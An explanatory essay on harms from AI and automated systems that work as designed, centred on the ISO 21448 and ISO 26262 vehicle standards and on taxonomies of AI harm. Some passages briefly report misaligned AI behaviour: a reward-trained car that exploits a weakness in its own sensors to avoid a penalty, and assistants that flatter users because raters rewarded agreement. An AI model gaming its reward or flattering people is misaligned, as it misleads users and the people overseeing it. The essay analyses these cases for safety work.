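# Harms from AI systems that work as designed

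## What safety engineers mean by a fault, and what that leaves out

An automated system can injure people even when nothing in it is broken and it does what its developers built it to do. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), gives an example involving automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision looks near. The system misidentifies a road sign on a motorway as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The camera works, the software runs as written, and the brakes respond to the command, but the recognition technique is not accurate enough to tell this sign from a car under these conditions.

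Carmakers already had a long standard on the safety of their electronics. Harm from systems that work as designed still needed a separate standard, because the older vocabulary was developed to describe things that break.

### Harm, hazard, risk and fault

ISO published the older standard, ISO 26262, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The standard defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, such as a car that brakes when it should not. It defines *risk* as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

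A hazard does not always lead to an accident. The guideline volume of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) explains that the outcome depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard when it occurs, and on whether the people involved can still control it. Sudden braking on an empty road frightens the driver, but it can kill someone if a lorry is ten metres behind. Engineers therefore grade each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and the grade, from A up to D, determines how rigorous the developer must be.

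Safety engineers aim to eliminate "unreasonable" risk, not all risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This seemingly technical definition therefore depends on a moral judgement that measurement cannot remove.

Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for users of safety-analysis software, defines a *fault* as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a whole system to fail. A fault can show up as an error, which is a gap between a computed value and the correct one, and the error can then cause a failure, which is the loss of a required function. For example, a loose connector makes a wheel-speed reading drop to zero, and the anti-lock brakes stop working. *Functional safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic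 systems. Malfunctioning means failing or behaving in a way the design did not intend.

ISO uses an airbag as its example. One hazard is that the airbag inflates without a crash. The engineers set a safety goal, that the airbag inflates only in a crash that calls for it, and then look for a design that meets the goal even if something breaks. They might fit two independent accelerometers, mounted at different angles, and two independent firing circuits. The charge goes off only if both circuits close, so a single broken sensor can't set it off.

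This is good engineering, and it protects against deviations from a design that is assumed to be sound. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function, meaning what the developer specified the system should do, is itself safe. Its scope excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when it is working properly. The scope statement in the British Standards Institution's *Road vehicles functional safety vocabulary* leaves the performance of functions such as brake systems and adaptive cruise control to other standards.

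Under ISO 21448, the intended behaviour is what the developer considers normal, *given the limits of the components and technology used*. A camera system with a known rate of misidentification is therefore behaving normally when it misreads the road sign, so there is no deviation or malfunction. Because ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, there is, strictly speaking, no hazard either, even though the car stops dead on a motorway. The airbag remedy would not help much, because a second copy of the same camera and software would probably misread the same sign.

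A bad specification could also be called a fault, since the developers should have specified a better system. The guideline volume of ISO 26262 lists design and specification problems among the causes of "systematic" faults, which developers build in, as opposed to faults caused by wear. ISO 21448 concedes that the limits it covers could also be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates them because they require different measures. That seems right, though it makes the boundary partly a matter of classification. An engineer who checks the braking software for coding errors will find none, so someone has to ask whether the function is safe on a real motorway even when implemented correctly.

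### Why learned systems strain the assumption

Conventional software starts from a written specification. For a car, engineers break the overall requirements down into requirements for each part, write code for each part, and check the result against the requirements at every level, from the parts up to the whole car. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined what happens to this process when developers train a component on data instead of programming it. The process depends on a complete specification of what the component should do, and nobody has written one for a pedestrian detector.

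Developers can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement, but they cannot write a rule that separates every pedestrian from every post and poster. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, Salay and colleagues suggest that such functions may be unspecifiable in principle, because people themselves seem to understand these categories partly through rules and partly through examples. Developers can put a few properties into words, but the software has to learn the rest from pictures. For example, if pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, the software can reject any "pedestrian" above that height.

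So developers collect examples, perhaps a million images with a label on each, and choose a *training objective*: a quantity that the training procedure pushes up or down by adjusting the system. In the simplest case it is the average error over the examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the detector with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. Training changes $\theta$ until $L$ is small.

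Developers can specify what they want from the detector only through the examples, the penalty, or checks they add by hand. A type of sign that appears in none of the images contributes nothing to the sum, and a rare one contributes almost nothing. If $\ell$ is the same for every mix-up, mistaking a sign for a car gets the same penalty as mistaking a bush for a tree, although only the first mistake stops a car at speed. Nobody decided that the system should brake for signs, but much of the desired behaviour was never written down, and the objective can reach a very good value without it.

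The same difficulty arises when other learned systems receive their objectives in other forms, such as rewards for good outcomes or written instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it in terms of sets. Only some of the policies a system could follow are acceptable to people, and the question is whether optimising the stated criterion can select a policy outside that acceptable set.

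Salay and colleagues point out that a trained model is correct "by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so a good fit is little evidence that the set was the right one. Developers must also expect a learned component to make occasional errors, and dangerous situations are often rare, with the fewest training examples. Of the 34 software techniques that ISO 26262 then listed for individual components, about 40 per cent did not apply to learned components. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no meaning for a neural network.

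Salay and colleagues proposed dropping the demand for a complete specification where the function involves perception. Developers would instead be asked for specifications for the training data, several recognisers trained on different data so that disagreement reveals a likely error, or a fixed set of safe actions from which the learned component may choose. Recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, but the argument concerns what developers can write down, and better accuracy does not give them a complete specification.

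Fitting a system to an objective can also produce a system with the wrong goals. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines *misalignment* as a situation in which an AI system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what humans intended, though some writers use the word more broadly. The *Playbook* divides malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", where a system stops working as intended for some other reason. The car on the motorway doesn't fit either category well, because its braking system has the goal its developers gave it, if it has a goal at all, and hasn't stopped working as intended.

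### How the gap got its own standard

Safety researchers knew that systems could cause harm without any broken parts well before machine learning reached cars. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, the MIT professor of aeronautics and engineering systems recalled how she came to the subject. About a week after she started her first faculty job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a new torpedo with fifteen microprocessors. She told him it sounded like a reliability problem, and he answered that it was a safety problem.

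The difference between reliability and safety is a central argument of *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011). The book defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. Leveson's definition of loss also includes money, equipment and information, so it is broader than *harm* in ISO 26262 and easier to apply to software that cannot physically injure anyone.

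Her best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the lander crashed. Both the legs and the software met their requirements, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore the leg sensors while the craft was more than forty metres up.

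Leveson also gives the everyday example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. We would not say the brakes failed, because they did all that their design allowed, but stopping in time would have required more. The lander's specification was incomplete, while the brakes reached their physical limit. ISO 21448 later grouped both kinds of shortcoming under the term *functional insufficiency*.

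Leveson claims that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years resulted from flawed requirements, and that coding errors played little part. Her more concrete evidence comes from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from wrong or missing requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft. Because these errors were caught in testing and came from only two space missions, they support Leveson's emphasis on requirements but are weaker evidence that flawed requirements caused nearly all serious accidents.

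Leveson was also correcting other theorists of accidents. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Charles Perrow had argued that some complex systems will inevitably have accidents because independent failures interact in ways nobody can foresee. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) noted that his account concentrates on failures, and that working parts can also interact dangerously.

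Carmakers still defined hazards in terms of malfunctions in 2017, when Salay and colleagues proposed a broader definition. Their proposal was about drivers, not cases like the road sign. As assistance improves, drivers may stop watching the road or lose the skill to take over, and people can then get hurt with no malfunction and, in some cases, no misuse. Salay and colleagues saw no need to broaden the definition for some odder hazards of machine learning. For example, a car trained by rewards might learn to exploit a weakness in its own sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to others. They traced that to a fault in the reward function, which ISO 26262 already covered.

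In January 2019, ISO published the first version of ISO 21448 as a "publicly available specification", a preliminary kind of document (ISO, 2019). Its main targets were emergency braking and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, where the human still has to watch the road. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, including cars that need no driver. It also added a part on what to monitor once customers are using the function. It leaves cyberattacks and the faults covered by ISO 26262 to other standards, and it identifies machine learning as an area where its concerns are particularly relevant.

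ISO's most important change here was to replace "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition of a hazard it took from ISO 26262. A hazard became a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. This is a bit circular, but it covers the car that brakes for a road sign without malfunctioning.

ISO is revising its 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality. The work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, and ISO opened the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope on the project page still has the 2022 wording. ISO is also revising the vocabulary of ISO 26262. Comments on that draft closed in March 2026, and it still covers only malfunctioning behaviour, so the two standards look likely to keep their separate scopes. China has a counterpart to the 2022 standard, GB/T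 43267, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), and an ISO committee is reviewing a draft on the safety of the intended functionality for earth-moving machinery.

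## How a limit of the intended function leads to harm

In ISO's vocabulary, the emergency brake that stops a car for a road sign has a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a shortcoming that contributes to hazardous behaviour in certain conditions. The shortcoming can be in the specification, which may be incomplete (an *insufficiency of specification*), or it can be a limit of technical capability (a *performance insufficiency*).

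ISO illustrates a poor specification with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. If the developers specified that distance incompletely, the car may follow too closely, and a better radar won't fix the problem. Another example is a system that can't process an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. As performance limits, ISO lists limited computing power, limited sensor range and limited actuation, such as brakes that can slow the car only so fast.

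Whether a shortcoming is one of performance or specification depends on what the developers specified. ISO treats a sensor's limited range as a performance shortcoming, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, treat a detection range that designers chose badly for the roads in question as an insufficiency of specification. Both classifications make sense. If the specification calls for 150 metres and the sensor reaches only 100 in rain, the shortcoming is in performance. It is in the specification if that calls for only 100 metres on a road that requires 150.

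*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that any system that senses the outside world has to build its picture from limited, incomplete and noisy information, so developers can't avoid limits entirely. ISO uses the term "functional insufficiency" only for limits that contribute to hazardous behaviour, and calls a limit a "potential" functional insufficiency until somebody has established that connection.

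### From a road sign to an injury

The path from limit to harm starts with a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that activates the insufficiency. ISO doesn't say what makes the emergency brake misread the sign, so suppose it is low sun on a large sign just beyond a bend. The same sign may cause no trouble at noon. Several conditions can also build up gradually, as when dirt collects on a lens while the daylight fades. The *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports a scheme that sorts triggering conditions into five groups: weather and light, the road and its surroundings, interference with communications, other road users, and the behaviour of the vehicle itself.

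The low sun affects the camera and the software that classifies its images. ISO calls this part of the car an element. The element then outputs "vehicle ahead", which is an *output insufficiency*, an inadequate output caused by the element's limits and not by a defect.

The effect of the wrong output depends on the rest of the car. If the braking function relies on the camera alone, the wrong output leads directly to hard braking, and the classifier has a *single-point* functional insufficiency. If the car brakes only when camera and radar agree, the classifier's insufficiency is *multiple-point*, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with another insufficiency, such as a radar that can't tell the echo of a metal sign from that of a car. How much the radar helps depends on how often the same sign causes errors in both sensors.

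The hard braking is the *hazardous behaviour*, which is defined for the vehicle as a whole. Failing to act can also be hazardous, such as not slowing down for a queue. From this point, exposure and control matter just as they do for a malfunction. ISO uses the term "hazardous event" for when the behaviour coincides with a situation in which it can do damage, such as a lorry close behind. Harm follows only if nobody controls the event well enough. In cars that a driver has to supervise, another insufficiency may contribute at this point, such as a monitoring camera that doesn't detect that the driver has stopped watching the road.

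In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), never defines hazardous behaviour, although it uses the phrase to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency. Defining hazardous behaviour by its causes or consequences would therefore be circular. They instead start from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Engineers who define hazardous behaviour differently will report different rates of it from the same drives.

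Putze and colleagues also show that several causal chains can lead to the same injury. In their example, an automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors have a limited view of the truck's load, so the car doesn't increase its distance, and the ice may fall on it. The developers have also specified a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. When the ice falls, the car may swerve towards a vehicle in the next lane, and other safety functions may then cut the manoeuvre short and leave the car in the path of the ice. The limited sensing is a performance insufficiency and the poor manoeuvre is an insufficiency of specification, and either can lead to the same injury to the passengers.

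### The probability of the whole chain

An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example of how to put numbers on such a chain:

$$r_{\text{harm}} = r_{\text{behaviour}}\times p_{\text{exposure}}\times p_{\text{no control}}\times p_{\text{severity}}$$

Here $r_{\text{harm}}$ is the rate of a given harm that the developer may accept, and $r_{\text{behaviour}}$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other three factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody then controls the event, and that an uncontrolled event is severe enough to count. A developer who knows those three can solve for $r_{\text{behaviour}}$ to find how often the car may behave hazardously.

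Putze and colleagues object that this leaves out every other chain that leads to the same harm. They also object that each probability is conditional only on the link just before it. Dense fog, for example, can hide a stopped car from the camera and also make it harder for the driver behind to react, so a figure for control that comes from clear days would be too optimistic. They propose adding up all the known chains and carrying every earlier link forward:

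$$P(H) \;\le\; \sum_{T,\,B,\,E} P(T)\; P(B \mid T)\; P(E \mid B,T)\; P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

Here $T$ is a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour, $E$ a hazardous event in which somebody is exposed, and $H$ the harm. The last factor includes the failure to control the event. The sum is an upper bound because it counts some injuries twice when chains overlap. The bound holds only if the developers have listed every chain that leads to the harm, which they can't know for certain.

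An invented example shows how the factors work together. Suppose a triggering condition occurs on 1 in 10,000 trips, and the car brakes wrongly in 2 per cent of those cases. Someone is close behind 10 per cent of the time, and half of those events end in an injury. The probability per trip is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.02\times 0.10\times 0.50=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

If a fleet makes 10 million trips a year, then on average the condition occurs on 1,000 of them, the cars brake wrongly on 20, somebody is close behind on 2, and 1 ends in an injury. If the events are independent, about 37 per cent of years will pass without an injury. A developer who waited for injury reports could see none in a year and conclude that the system had no problem, although cars had braked wrongly about twenty times.

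By the same arithmetic, if the acceptable level were one injury in 100 million trips, the developer could reach it either by cutting wrong braking from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent or by switching the function off in nine-tenths of the situations where the condition occurs. A second triggering condition with the same figures would double the total injury rate and use up any margin below the acceptable level.

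Real figures are much harder to obtain. ISO's example takes the later probabilities as known from field data, but they depend on the system. Putze and colleagues note that even the chance of a truck being in front changes if the car mainly uses motorways or is allowed to drive itself only in traffic jams, so a figure from ordinary drivers may not apply. The *State of the Art Study* adds that crash records, weather records and road maintenance reports need a new kind of analysis before they can be used to estimate how often triggering conditions occur, and that these conditions also depend on one another. Putze and colleagues leave the question of how to obtain and validate the probabilities to later work.

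ISO 21448 does not require developers to do the calculation. The initial risk evaluation only has to establish whether severity and controllability are zero, and it leaves out exposure. Putze and colleagues consider this a possible step backwards from the graded scheme for malfunctions in ISO 26262, and they find no general justification for it. I think the formula is most useful for now as a check on an argument, because a developer who uses it has to say which link makes an accident unlikely.

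### Single errors and patterns of errors

The formula treats the car's wrong response as a single event, but a camera delivers a stream of images, and the software may get some right and others wrong. Czarnecki and Kuwajima refined ISO's chain to account for this. In their model, STEAM (the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), a sequence of errors with a certain size and timing links an element's limit to the car's behaviour.

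They work through a car that approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. It should stop five metres short. With gentle braking of 1 m/s² this takes 15 seconds, which at ten images a second makes 150 frames. When the software misses the vehicle, the car stops braking, and if it has already slowed down it speeds up again. When the vehicle reappears, the car has to brake harder to make up for the lost distance:

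$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{v^2}{2(d-5)}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $d$ the distance to the vehicle in metres. The brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s².

In this model, the car cannot hit the vehicle if the software misses it in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames. If the software misses it in 19 or more, whether they collide depends on when the misses occur. Two seconds of misses at the start raise the required braking from 1 to about 1.4 m/s², a change a passenger would hardly notice. But two seconds of misses are enough to cause a collision if they begin when the car is about eight metres away and moving at 2.5 m/s. In an example from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, two interruptions in detection totalling four seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, as does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

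They find these thresholds by working backwards from the collision. They ask which interruptions of braking could cause it, then which errors in the distance estimate could cause those interruptions, then which missed detections could cause those errors. A short gap in detection may not interrupt the braking, because the car has a tracker, software that keeps an object on record through a few missed frames. The figure of 19 is for one speed and one scene. It assumes perfect measurements of speed and distance whenever the vehicle is detected, and no delay in the car's reactions. A real car would have less room for error, but timing would still matter.

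An average error rate can therefore mislead. A detector that misses 18 frames in every approach has a miss rate of 12 per cent and never causes a collision in this scene. Another detector might miss only one unusual type of trailer, but miss it in every frame. If one approach in a hundred involves such a trailer, this detector's miss rate is only 1 per cent, but the vehicle hits every one of these trailers unless someone intervenes.

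The target for a stop-sign detector in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how the problem gets into requirements. The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. The car has many chances to detect each sign, and the system's architect decides how many detections are enough for a safe response. Twenty misses in a row would practically never happen if misses were independent, but a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. If the 95 per cent is read as an average over all frames, a car could meet the requirement and still miss one sign in twenty completely. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests that requirements may also limit the number of successive errors, or demand that errors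 be spread evenly over different types of input, and the trailer detector would fail to meet either requirement.

### Why learned components have these limits

Burton also asks where the limits come from. Since nobody can write down the correct output for every image, Burton states the safety requirement as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G\big(i, M(i)\big)$$

For every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$, the system's output $M(i)$ must satisfy the guarantee $G$. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as $G$. Developers have to define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many consecutive mistakes the car can tolerate. ISO's two kinds of insufficiency fit this scheme fairly well. If $G$ is too weak to keep people safe, or the roads don't meet $A$, the specification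 is at fault in the everyday sense. If the model violates $G$ on an input that meets $A$, its performance is insufficient.

In Burton's causal model, limitations in the training data or in the design of the model leave it with insufficiencies, and certain inputs then expose them. The result is an *error*, a wrong output from the model. It becomes a *failure* only if the later processing steps don't compensate for it and the system may act unsafely. A pedestrian detector can go wrong in several ways:

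- The training images contain a misleading regularity. If most of the pedestrians stand near zebra crossings, the model may learn to respond to the stripes and detect people who aren't there.
- The examples leave part of the task underspecified, and people can't check enough of the model's answers to notice. The model then generalises badly and misses people it should detect.
- The model is sensitive to tiny changes in an image, so a little noise can make a person disappear from its output.
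- The roads in use differ from the roads in the training data, which Burton calls distributional shift.

The remedies also differ. Developers can balance the training set, or train on deliberately disturbed images to make the model less sensitive to disturbances. For false detections caused by distributional shift, Burton's analysis lists only a check during operation that flags unfamiliar inputs, and no remedy at design time. Missed detections can be harder to notice than false ones. Software can discard a "pedestrian" that appears for only a tenth of a second, but it has nothing to examine when a real person never appears in the output, unless another sensor has detected them.

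Burton recommended that the standards then in preparation refer to a causal model. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) contains one and uses it to derive safety requirements. The document extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that use AI. The scope published by BSI includes output insufficiencies as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. In the model, an "AI triggering condition" can activate either a fault or a functional insufficiency, and both lead to an "AI error" that may spread through the system. Engineers can therefore use the same diagram to trace errors in systems that are broken and in systems that work as designed, although the remedies differ.

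ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions that ISO 21448 leaves out because they don't depend on watching the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the document to software that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. But ISO leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk of the whole car into error rates for the AI component. That work hasn't been done for level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Putze and colleagues had the same difficulty with the later factors of their formula.

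It is harder to find the causal chain behind an actual failure than to draw a hypothetical one. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) disturbed 1,996 clips of real driving in seven ways, including fog, rain and excess brightness, and examined what different explanation methods produced for one driving model. In one failure caused by brightness, SHAP, a popular method that ranks inputs by how much they contribute to a prediction, ranked brightness eighth. A ranking also doesn't show how causes lead to effects, so SHAP couldn't have supplied the chain even if it had ranked brightness first. A method that does link causes to effects found a path from the disturbance to the car's trajectory for only three of the seven disturbances. Software trained to diagnose the disturbance from later signals was right about 30 per cent of the time, no better than always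 naming the most common one. The study covers a single model, but it suggests that an engineer with a complete recording of a failure may still not know which condition triggered it.

The vocabulary may change again. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. The scope of a planned successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, refers to "AI errors" and no longer lists output insufficiencies separately.

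### The same chain outside a car

Suppose a pharmacy runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. A customer asks whether a new painkiller is safe with another drug, and names that drug by a brand sold only abroad. The brand name is the triggering condition. It was too rare in the training data for the model to connect it with the right substance. Because of this performance insufficiency, the model answers that the two drugs don't interact. The hazardous behaviour of the whole system is displaying that answer without a warning or a referral. A pharmacist at the counter may still notice the mistake. If nobody does, the customer takes both drugs and falls ill.

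Most of the links carry over fairly easily, and so does the difference between single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies. If the pharmacy checked every answer against a database of interactions, the wrong answer would reach the customer only if the database also lacked the foreign brand.

Exposure changes more. On a road, people are exposed if they are in the way at that moment, whereas the pharmacy's customer has to read the answer, believe it and act on it, perhaps days later or on behalf of a relative. How many people do so depends partly on how confidently the assistant phrases its answers, so the developer can't measure exposure separately from the system. The outcome may also differ. Illness fits ISO's definition of harm, but if an assistant gave bad advice about a pension, a customer would lose money, which ISO doesn't count. Putze and colleagues note that other safety standards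 define harm more broadly, to include damage to property.

Open-ended tasks are harder to specify. A car's developers can at least describe the roads and weather in which it may drive, but the pharmacy's customers can type anything, so there is no comparable list of conditions to sum over and no short guarantee $G$ that fits every question. Language models cause difficulties even inside a vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model's behaviour fits what people value. The paper also examines delay, which fits ISO 21448 better because a correct answer that arrives after the car has passed the junction is a performance insufficiency.

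The chain from limit to harm fits worst when harm builds up slowly. Putze and colleagues define a hazardous event as something that happens at one point in time. An assistant that reassures an anxious person every evening may leave that person more anxious after six months, although no single reply was dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's idea of a hazardous pattern fits better, but their pattern lasts 15 seconds, and the laws of motion determine when it ends in a crash. There is no known equation that does the same for anxiety. To detect this kind of harm, a developer would have to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use the assistant.

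## Telling these harms apart from faults, misalignment and misuse

When an automated system is involved in an injury or a financial loss, an investigator has to work back from the harm to its cause. That cause might be a broken part, a gap in the specification, a system with the wrong goal or a person who meant harm, and it determines who has to act. A garage can replace a broken camera, but if the camera works and the recognition technique is too weak, every car of that model needs a change.

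### Four questions to sort a case

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Did the system deviate from its specification? If so, there is a fault.
2. Did it pursue a goal other than the one its developers intended? If so, it is misaligned.
3. Did anyone mean harm? If so, the case is one of misuse, an attack, or a system built to do damage.
4. Would a perfect copy of the same design, with no broken parts or coding errors, have done the same in the same situation? If so, the cause lies in the design or in the setting.

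For the emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the answers are no, no, no and yes, so the brake has a functional insufficiency. For anti-lock brakes that stop working because of a loose connector, the answers are yes, no, no and no.

An investigator needs a specification to say that a system deviated, though, and there may be several. If the carmaker's top-level requirement is "brake only for obstacles", the car violated it on the motorway, but the camera still met its specification if a more detailed document accepts that it will misidentify a few signs. ISO 21448 allows the limit to be read as a systematic fault, but whether it looks like one depends largely on which document the investigator uses.

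Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, ran into the same problem when they tried to define what it means for an AI system to work. "Fit for its intended use" fails if the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" fails if the vendor specified something that doesn't solve the customer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone affected" is so broad that it includes wider ethical complaints. They gave up on a precise definition and catalogued the ways systems fail.

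Intent is also hard to establish. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as a spectrum. Developers may intend harm, recklessly ignore an obvious danger, neglect to think about the effects, or cause an accident nobody could have foreseen. Outsiders rarely learn how a company made its decision, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is reasonable for counting incidents, but it groups some reckless decisions with honest oversights.

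People can also use a system wrongly without meaning any harm. In one example from Raji and colleagues, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches much more likely. This fits the idea of foreseeable misuse, but Raji and colleagues count it as a failure of the system, because the designers could have added a warning or an error message for poor photographs.

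Asking whether a perfect copy of the system would cause the same harm separates a defective unit from a weak design, but it doesn't rule out misalignment or misuse. Every copy of a misaligned model would also behave badly, and so would every copy of a system used by the same criminal. A "yes" therefore points to a functional insufficiency only if the answers to the other three questions are "no".

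It isn't clear what would count as a perfect copy of a trained system. Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities, and its team had to throw out two-thirds of the historical records because of data entry errors and entries that made no sense. Raji and colleagues classify this as bad implementation of a reasonable plan. But if the data are part of the design, a perfect copy would contain the same bad data and make the same cuts to assistance. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies can act differently in the same situation. For these models, the answer is how often a perfect copy would cause the harm, rather than a yes or no.

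The question about goals causes the most disagreement, because people differ over whose intentions count.

### Where existing schemes put these harms

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by the countermeasures they call for. In *misuse*, a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing it. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The four areas can overlap, and they don't cover every risk.

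"Knowing" has a technical meaning here. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system can't put it into words. By contrast, an assistant that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

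This definition gives an odd result for the emergency brake. If nothing in the network's activity distinguishes the sign from a vehicle, the braking is a mistake. If a probe could find the difference but the rest of the network didn't use it, the same braking starts to look like misalignment. Few engineers would say that the brake knew it shouldn't stop. Shah and colleagues probably wouldn't either, since they classify an AI system's taking a sarcastic remark seriously and recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza as a mistake. But they count biased loan decisions as misalignment, as well as flattery by assistants whose human raters rewarded agreement. A safety engineer could call either one an insufficiency of specification.

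The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers only general-purpose AI. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and malfunctions into "reliability challenges" and loss of control. A system is reliable to the extent that it functions as its developer or user intended. Unreliable systems have cited nonexistent court cases and a nonexistent discount for bereaved passengers. Harm from a system that works as its developer intended has no obvious place in this scheme, unless it is widespread enough to be systemic.

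Raji and colleagues built their scheme from 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. Its four groups are impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Within engineering, they separate design failures, where the specification doesn't suit the task, from implementation failures, where somebody carried out a sensible plan badly. ISO makes a similar distinction between insufficiencies of specification and faults.

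ISO also has a category for missing safety features. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence by waving at it, then discovered in testing that the sensor could switch the alarm off by accident. ISO's term for the gesture detector's flaw is a single-point insufficiency, because nothing else in the alarm could make up for the detector's error.

ISO's chain fits impossible tasks less well. Software meant to detect criminality from a face cannot work under any conditions, because a face contains no such information. It therefore has no triggering condition to find, such as low sun or a dirty lens, and testing it under more conditions would only postpone the decision to abandon it.

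The table applies the four schemes to three cases. Shah and colleagues classify flattery as misalignment, and Hoffmann classifies the scheduling software as integration harm. The other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | Car brakes for a road sign | Assistant flatters because raters rewarded it | Scheduling software cuts costs as asked, and staff suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Misalignment | Between mistake and structural risk |
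| Hoffmann | AI failure | AI failure | Integration harm |
| Bengio and colleagues | Outside the scope; closest to a reliability challenge | Misalignment through a misspecified goal | No clear place |
| Raji and colleagues | Design or robustness failure | Design failure | Design failure, if it counts as a failure at all |

Hoffmann's scheme has six mechanisms. Three involve intent: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and *integration harm*, which arises when somebody puts a working system into a setting it doesn't fit. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, then checked them on a random sample of 200.

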